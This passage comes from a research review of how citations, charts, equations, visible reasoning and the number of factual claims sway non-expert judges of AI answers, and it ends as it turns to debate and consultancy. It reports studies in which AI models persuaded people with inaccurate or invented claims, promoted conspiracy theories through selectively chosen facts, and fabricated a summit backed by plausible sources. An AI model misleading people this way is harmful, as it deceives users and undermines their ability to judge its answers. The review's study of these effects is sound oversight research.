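The main comparison between groups again did not adjust for repeated ratings by the same person. But the researchers also randomly reshuffled people's group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce effects this large. This happened in 3% of the reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The effect of references therefore holds up, though less firmly than the main analysis suggests. The effect was significant for only three of the nine queries.

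To test whether bad links reduce trust, Li and Aral replaced one reference in some of the answers. On five queries the new link was broken, and on two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was 0.021 points lower, but the difference was not significant. Li and Aral concluded that references raise trust even when they are invented or broken.

This claim goes further than the experiment can show. Each altered answer had only one bad link among valid ones, so the experiment didn't compare a wholly invented list with no list. For broken links, the 95% confidence interval allows a loss of at most about 0.05 points, which is less than the references added. For irrelevant links, it allows a loss of up to 0.14 points, enough to cancel the benefit. The experiment therefore gives useful evidence about a broken link in an otherwise good list, but little about irrelevant links like those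 in the warfarin example.

Participants spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had references, but the researchers found no evidence that participants noticed bad references. The experiment took place in spring 2024, when many participants had little experience of AI search. Frequent users of such tools responded to references about as much as people who rarely used them, which is some reason to think the effect hasn't disappeared since.

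### When sources exposed wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared right answers with wrong ones, which neither of the two experiments above did. They found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

In one experiment, 308 US adults were given eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The experiment used hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. The suggestion came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. Participants then gave their own answers.

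| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the AI gave neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions to which the wrong answer seemed more plausible.

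The ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment were much like those in the other experiments, although its result looks like the opposite of theirs. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that sources make wrong answers look better supported. They found the benefit of sources because they also recorded which answer people gave.

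The benefit seems to have come partly from people who opened the links. However, 189 of the 308 never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still usually gave the wrong answer, but they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had no sources. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

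The most important difference between the experiments was probably the content of the links. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so someone who opened one could often find the fact that showed Theta was wrong. In written comments, 45 participants said they departed from Theta's answer because the sources conflicted with it. Readers can't find such a correction if the link is broken or leads to a page about something else. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources might even make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

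The questions also differed. Anyone can look up and compare the populations of Brazil and South America. A participant in Li and Aral's experiment who followed a link about gun control and crime would have found it much harder to tell whether the answer was right. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also had a clear reason to check, since they had to find the one correct answer to each question.

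The warfarin patient's twenty trials would offer less protection, because none of them openly contradicts the wrong answer. Even a patient who opened them would have to notice who was left out of the trials and understand why that matters. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that citations help non-expert judges when the sources plainly contradict a wrong answer, but an adviser who chooses the sources can leave out the ones that do.

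### Counting sources instead of reading them

People check few citations even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every system, yet students mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. Kim and colleagues saw far more clicking, about 64%, in a preliminary study of 16 people who thought aloud as they worked. People may check more when they know a researcher is paying attention.

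*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes three evaluators who judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. The evaluators tended to link credibility to the number of sources, which a reader can see without opening them, instead of to the sources' authenticity or relevance. They sometimes gave good scores to answers whose sources were unreliable or wouldn't open, and poor scores to accurate answers with good sources.

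All three evaluators belonged to the research team, so the study can't show how common the habit is. It also can't show that the number of sources caused the scores, because it didn't vary that number while keeping the answers the same. But the evaluators were academics who knew the study's purpose, so the habit isn't confined to casual users.

### How often citations hold up

The harm from this depends on how often the citations in real AI answers fail to support the claims. Recent audits mostly measure other things, such as whether the cited pages exist and come from good sources.

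Invented links seem to be rare when an AI system searches the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports averages of one to eight citations per answer, depending on the system and setting, with only 1–2% of citations invented. The audit of fake citations described in the first section found far more. One likely reason is that the search agents took most of their links directly from search results. They cited between 1.7% and 40% of the links their searches returned, so the reader sees a selection of what the system found.

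The quality of sources varies more. Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references that the nine systems gave in July 2025, scoring each out of 20 for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer, with an average score of 15.5. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS gave 4.0, with an average of 11.7. DeepSeek gave the fewest references, 2.1 per answer, but its sources were the most authoritative.

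Claude gave exactly ten references for every question, which the researchers attributed to a fixed setting. A count that never changes can't help a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one (its likelihood ratio is 1). Newer models have since replaced the ones in this audit and may cite differently.

Asking another AI model to check the references may not help much. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged whether each of 100 references was valid. Half were valid, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, but the models averaged 38%. The best model reached 56%, rejecting all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

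None of these three audits measured how often a cited page supports the claim attached to it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier human evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Fletcher and Verckist, which found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI answers. Sourcing errors made up a large part of the total, but the 45% figure counts answers with significant problems of any kind, so the share of citations that fail to support their claims could be higher or lower.

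Oliveira and colleagues asked Google's Gemini about a summit they had invented, on AI and democracy, in Brussels in April 2025. Gemini described the event, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources. The sources covered topics that such a summit might have discussed, but none of them was about the summit, so checking only that they were real and reputable would not have revealed that the event never happened.

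## Do charts, formulas and long explanations make an answer look correct?

A reader could check a citation by opening the source, but a chart, an equation or a page of reasoning is part of the answer, and the reader has to understand it to check it. Non-expert judges often can't, so they may give these displays credit just for looking scientific or thorough. The evidence for this is stronger for some kinds of display than for others.

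### Charts

The idea that a chart persuades just by being there comes mainly from a 2014 paper by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. Tal described their experiments in *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015), an article in The Jury Expert for people who prepare court cases. In the first experiment, 61 people read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47% in its maker's trials. Half of them also saw a bar chart of the two figures. On a scale from 1 to 9, people who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on average, and the others rated it at 6.12. Of those who saw the chart, 97% said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of the others. In groups this small, that means one person who saw the chart said no, compared with ten who didn't see it.

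The second experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result (5.75 with a chart and 4.66 without). The two groups were equally good at reporting the size of the reduction, so Tal concluded that the chart hadn't worked by helping people understand or remember the text. He thinks people associate charts with science. In support of this, the chart had more effect on students who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science".

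Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested another explanation, that the chart had helped people judge how well the drug worked. They ran four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms with 623 people, more than five times as many as in the two original chart experiments combined. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly.

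The original finding therefore has little support. With about 30 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a bar chart that repeats two numbers. Tal reports another experiment with 111 people that also favoured charts, but it came from the same laboratory. The *Blinded with science* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only Dragicevic and Jansen's attempt and records it as failed. Another reason for caution is that journals have retracted other papers by Wansink. The atlas entry doesn't mention a retraction of this one, but its purpose is to track replications.

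### When a chart informs

Even if the original result were reliable, it wouldn't show that the chart persuaded people just by its appearance, because it may also have given them information. The text described the fall from 87% to 47% as "a drop of forty percent". It is a drop of 40 percentage points, or 46% of the original rate, so a reader could have thought the drug less effective than it was. Two bars, one about half as high as the other, would correct that.

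The chart also seems to have shown that the company compared people who took the drug with a control group who didn't, which the text never mentioned. A maker of courtroom graphics, whose reply appeared with Tal's article, complained that the chart used the confusing terms "control" and "drug". Anyone who understood those labels had a good reason to trust the result more.

Asking people to recall the reduction can't rule out these explanations, since someone can remember "forty percent" without grasping the size of the effect. A better experiment would vary the drug as well as the chart. Suppose one drug cuts colds from 87% to 47% and another cuts them from 87% to 84%, and half the readers of each drug's description also see a chart of the same figures. If the chart helps people see the size of the effect, it should raise ratings of the first drug and lower ratings of the second. If it persuades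 only as decoration, it should raise both. A third version, with a chart of data that the text leaves out, would show how much people learn from the data itself.

The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler found that charts of relevant data reduced misperceptions more than text did, according to the World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018). But a chart of real data can be irrelevant, as a chart of the twenty ibuprofen trials would be for the warfarin patient.

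All the drug experiments compared text alone with text plus a single chart, so they did not test whether ten charts persuade more than one.

### Equations and brain scans

An equation can impress people who can't tell that it is meaningless. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. To one of the two, Eriksson added a sentence that said a mathematical model had been developed "to describe sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract involved sequential effects.

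The added sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those in other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Eriksson also reports no effect among people with medical degrees, but there were only 16 of them. Their average gain was 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.5 to 11.5, so the experiment provides little evidence about doctors.

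The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Knowing enough mathematics to see that the equation made no sense may protect people better than experience of reading research, but Eriksson didn't measure participants' mathematical ability.

Brain images mislead people less than their reputation suggests. In a well-known 2008 study by McCabe and Castel, described in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, people saw more scientific merit in psychological research when it came with brain images than with bar charts or plain text. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to replicate one of the study's experiments ten times, with 1,971 people. Participants read a news article about using brain scans to detect criminals, with or without a picture of a brain,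 and rated their agreement with its conclusion from 1 to 4. When the researchers combined their data with the original results, the picture raised agreement by only 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in McCabe and Castel's data alone.

Irrelevant words about the brain had more effect than pictures of it. Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of a study by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who had given people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones merely restated the finding. Some explanations began with an irrelevant statement that brain scans had linked the finding to a particular brain circuit. Across the original study and the replications, this addition raised satisfaction with bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the scale's range, compared with 2% for the picture.

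The difference may arise because the article in the picture experiments was already about neuroscience. Michael and colleagues suggest that the words may have impressed readers so much that the picture added little. The ten replications are good evidence that a brain picture adds little to such an article, but they can't show that pictures never matter.

As with the equation, expertise seems to help people resist irrelevant neuroscience. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, who ranged from those without a high school diploma to senior neuroscientists. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. People at every level rated good explanations above bad ones, but the differences were surprisingly small.

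The effect doesn't appear with every text or audience. Väth and colleagues also report ratings by 887 biology and biochemistry students, collected in lectures between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, the irrelevant sentence lowered the average rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of a bad one. All the students read about the same psychological finding, so the result may be specific to that text. Bennett and McLaughlin, whom Väth and colleagues cite, found a mild effect overall in a meta-analysis of 60 experiments.

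The extra sentence doesn't seem to work by making the explanation longer. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, Weisberg and other colleagues found in later experiments that the effect didn't depend on length or jargon.

### Longer explanations from AI models

Longer AI answers, however, do seem to raise people's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people questions with an AI model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

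Each answer came in one of three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it, in about nine words. The short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115. The researchers also varied whether the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, to separate the effect of length from that of confident wording.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The likelihood ratio in favour of a real difference was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short versus none.

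The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more probable if the explanations made no difference than if they did.

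Adding a short explanation to a bare answer adds reasons as well as words, so it doesn't test the effect of length alone. Comparing short explanations with long ones tests length more directly, but the long ones may also contain more reasons. In both comparisons, the extra material raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, and better models might write explanations with more useful clues, or ones that are just more persuasive.

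A few words about certainty can be more useful than a long explanation. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's stated certainty matched its internal probability, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the ordinary explanations.

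### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems now show users part or a summary of the reasoning they generate before answering. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether the amount of visible reasoning matters. In their preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each of 40 candidates would be hired. They first decided alone, then saw an AI model's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and one saw three.

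For the first 20 candidates, people had the same information as the AI. They agreed with it 88.7% of the time when it gave no reasoning, 90.0% when it gave brief reasoning and 90.7% when it gave extensive reasoning. For the other 20, people also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have. Agreement was 77.3% with no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

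Seeing any reasoning therefore made people agree with the AI more, but seeing three times as many lines made no significant difference. Ding and colleagues found something similar when they compared one citation with five. This result may only seem to conflict with the one on long explanations, because the two experiments measured different things. A longer explanation could make someone more confident in an answer without changing whether they accept it. The brief reasoning may also have been long enough to produce most of the effect. None of these experiments used AI-written research reports of several pages, so they can't show whether trust keeps rising at that length.

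When people and the AI had the same information, the AI was more accurate than people were on their own, so agreeing with it more helped slightly. Agreeing more hurt when people had important information that the AI lacked, in this case the personality rating. Having the rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 among those who saw extensive reasoning.

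Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) examined right and wrong answers separately in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of the graduates could solve. Each person judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people.

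| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation of why the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that visible reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided explanation fits that claim better because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Only the arguments for and against clearly lowered the share of wrong answers accepted in this sample.

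Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups could be chance. The margin is wider if each person's judgements resemble each other. The two largest increases, both for right answers, are only about 14 points, and the fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about half that. The experiment gives some reason to try showing both sides, but it doesn't establish that this works.

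People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They accepted 87% of the answers whose full reasoning they found helpful, although only about 55% of those answers were right. They were also more likely to say that the one-sided explanations (83%) than the full reasoning (56.5%) helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards to justify the answers.

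In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers put errors into a model's reasoning and found a similar problem. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who missed an error often trusted the flawed reasoning.

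## Do more factual claims persuade even when some are false?

Longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers did not count the factual claims in the explanations. Long answers usually contain more factual claims than short ones, and the claims could matter more than the length. Two large studies led by Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford counted the claims AI models made while arguing for political positions in text conversations. People's opinions shifted more when the models made more claims, even though some of the claims were false.

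### Counting claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model that tried to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

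The researchers used GPT-4o to list every checkable factual claim in each message, which gave 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also counted and scored the claims in 198 messages by hand. Their counts correlated with the AI's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84, so both measures seem good enough for comparing large groups of conversations.

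Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out their views before arguing. The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive and produced the most claims. It moved agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible.

Across the eight instructions, claim density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99), but the estimate of 0.30 points is more precise (0.23 to 0.38). Across every combination of model, training method and instruction, claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion, and 75% among models that AI companies had themselves trained for conversation.

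Newer models may make claims more often. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model given the same persuasion prompt made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study.

### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

In the 2025 study, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation without the instruction to use facts and more than 25 with it, while the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. If we round the counts to 10 and 25, accurate claims doubled from about 8 to 16 per conversation, and inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to more than 9.

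Training for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict only how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had the AI write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. With Meta's open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

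False claims might have caused the extra persuasion, or they might have been a by-product of making more claims. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use invented information. It became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. This makes it more likely that the false claims were a by-product, but it doesn't show whether readers noticed them.

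### AI against debaters and canvassers

If AI models persuade by making many claims quickly, they should beat even skilled people, who can't type that fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, a person or an AI model argued for one of ten UK policy positions, and the researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. They told the AI models to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

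The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Before the second experiment, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. The third experiment used professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

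| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The changes are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The row for coached debaters compares them with the AI in the same experiment, and the other rows use estimates pooled across all three experiments.

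The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The second experiment therefore added an AI limited to roughly human message length and speed, averaging 55 words per message with a 92-second delay. These limits cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

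### Was it the claims?

The limit must have caused the loss of persuasion, because the researchers assigned people to the two versions of the AI at random. But the limit changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. A reader who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of objections or get bored. People rated the limited AI about 6 or 7 points lower out of 100 on how much they enjoyed talking to it and how well they felt it understood them. The largest drops, about 12 points each, were in how strong people found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned. This fits the idea that the number of claims matters, but a short message might seem less informative however many claims it makes.

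Conversations with both versions of the AI lasted about six and a half turns. Multiplying turns by words per message gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation without the limit and 350 with it. Words fell by about 82% and claims by about 68%, so the limited AI made more claims per word. To separate the effects of claims and length, an experiment would have to vary only the number of claims, keeping length and delay the same. Hackenburg and colleagues put claims and words into one statistical model and found that claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. This suggests that the number of claims matters more than length, but people and models that make more claims per word may also argue better in other ways.

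The results for the coached debaters fit the idea that more claims persuade more about as well as they fit no effect. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but this was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. When the AI was limited, its claims fell from 37 to 12 and its persuasiveness fell by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved. At that rate, the debaters' extra claims should have gained them about 1.6 points. They actually gained 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes both 1.6 and zero.

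The tie between the coached debaters and the limited AI is harder to explain. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters fewer than 5. If each claim had the same effect here, the AI should have won by more than 3 points, well outside the confidence interval. The debaters may have chosen better claims or made up the difference with other skills. The number of claims matters less in this comparison than the size of the AI's overall lead suggests.

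The researchers also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims predicted average persuasion with an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be an exact prediction. Averaging removes almost all the differences between individuals, so this result doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changed their mind and another didn't. The groups also differed in other ways, since the AI models that made the most claims wrote the longest messages and replied fastest.

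In an analysis of individual conversations, the AI was not clearly more persuasive than people once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims. But adjusting for anything else that rises with the number of claims could have the same result.

### True and false claims

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion (R² = 0.75) less well than the total number of claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this to mean that the number of claims drives persuasion whether or not they are accurate. The comparison is weak because it uses only 13 groups. If the groups are treated as independent points, the 95% intervals for R² overlap, at roughly 0.67 to 0.97 for all claims and 0.36 to 0.92 for accurate ones.

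The conversations themselves provide better evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. People could barely tell an accurate partner from an inaccurate one, even though most of them were discussing issues that are often in the news.

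Accuracy can still matter when it limits what a persuader can say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of these theories as false, so arguing for one usually meant arguing for a false claim.

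With its standard settings, GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against it. In the next experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.6. The number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed, at 12.0 compared with 12.6 before. The share of clearly false claims among those made in favour of a theory fell from 23% to 6%.

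Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. But even when it did, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. So the same number of claims persuaded people less when the model couldn't make them up.

This can be true even if readers are as bad at spotting false claims as the political study suggests. Most policy questions have plenty of facts on both sides, so an honest advocate doesn't run out of them. But a convincing case for a false theory is harder to build, as dkl9 pointed out, especially for an advocate that can't invent facts.

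True claims can also mislead. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues think the model persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. As with the warfarin patient's twenty ibuprofen trials, checking that each claim was true would not have protected these readers.

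### Three explanations

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why people who hear more claims might be more persuaded, and their data can't separate them:

- Each extra claim may persuade a little.
- More claims may make it more likely that the person hears one they are receptive to.
- The number of claims may act as a heuristic cue to the strength of the case, as on Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route.

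To illustrate the second explanation, suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of changing a particular person's mind. The probability that at least one claim does so is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. Doubling the number to 74 would raise the probability only to 98%. An adviser with a wrong answer could benefit from adding claims even if the judge considered every one seriously, because each is another chance to find a point that the judge can't rebut.

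The explanations differ most on whether adding irrelevant claims would make a conversation more persuasive. It should if people respond to the number of claims, but it should have little effect if they respond to the content. None of these experiments added irrelevant claims to an otherwise identical conversation.

Some evidence suggests that choosing claims well matters more than making many of them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 talk to Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had explained why. The usual conversations averaged 26.2 claims and lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to keep its replies as short as possible, it used about half as many words and made an average of 17.7 claims, but lowered belief by 13.8 points. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it lowered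 belief by only 3.8 points.

If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the 2025 political study, the short conversations should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive, because they had 8.5 fewer claims. After adjusting for initial belief, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more, which excludes a drop that large. This counts against a fixed value per claim, although a claim may be worth a different amount in arguments about conspiracy theories than about policy.

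The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the total effect, so extra claims may still help modestly. The shorter replies also kept most of their evidence and dropped much of the rapport-building, so the model may have cut the claims that mattered least. Costello and colleagues suggest that choosing the right counterevidence may matter more than citing a lot of it. This would fit the second explanation, since a model given someone's reasons for a belief doesn't need many attempts to find a relevant point.

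### From opinions to right answers

Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so someone who changes their mind about one has not necessarily made a mistake. The political studies can therefore show that making more claims is associated with more persuasion, but not that the claims make people worse at judging what is true.

They also measured opinions minutes after the conversation, and most of the change didn't last. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, though the true effect could be zero.

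Under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' if people had used its many claims mainly as a cue. It didn't fade faster, but too little of the effect remained to compare the two rates confidently.

More information doesn't increase every kind of persuasion. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised the share of people who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other instructions. In the second experiment, giving information was the least effective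 of eight strategies for getting signatures. Rating an answer as correct is probably closer to stating an opinion than to signing a petition, so the results on opinions seem the better guide to how judges respond.

AI can also persuade people on questions with right answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to two-choice quiz questions. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. People got 82.4% right when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. If Claude argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, their average would be about 68.8%, slightly lower than for people who took the quiz alone.

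The quiz study counted words, not claims. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14. Liu and colleagues looked for features of the text that might explain why people followed Claude's advice more often than the humans'. They emphasise words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", because only these had a statistically significant role when all the features were analysed together. But these words accounted for only about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point advantage. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. In the 2026 political study, the AI used fewer words of extreme certainty than the human persuaders did, so these words can't explain its advantage there.

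People don't easily learn from conversation alone that an adviser is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions, one at a time, with an AI assistant. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference.

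## Do debate and consultancy protect judges from a large but misleading case?

In Jones and colleagues' experiment, nobody contradicted the assistant that was always wrong. In a debate, a second adviser has an incentive to point out what the first left out. If this works, a large but misleading case should persuade fewer judges in a debate than in a consultancy.

Most experiments on this question compared how often judges were right in debate and in consultancy. They show whether an opponent helps judges against a misleading case in general, but not whether one helps against a large case, because they didn't vary how much evidence each side offered. Only one experiment, from October 2026, deliberately made one side's case bigger.

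### A consultancy and a debate about the same story

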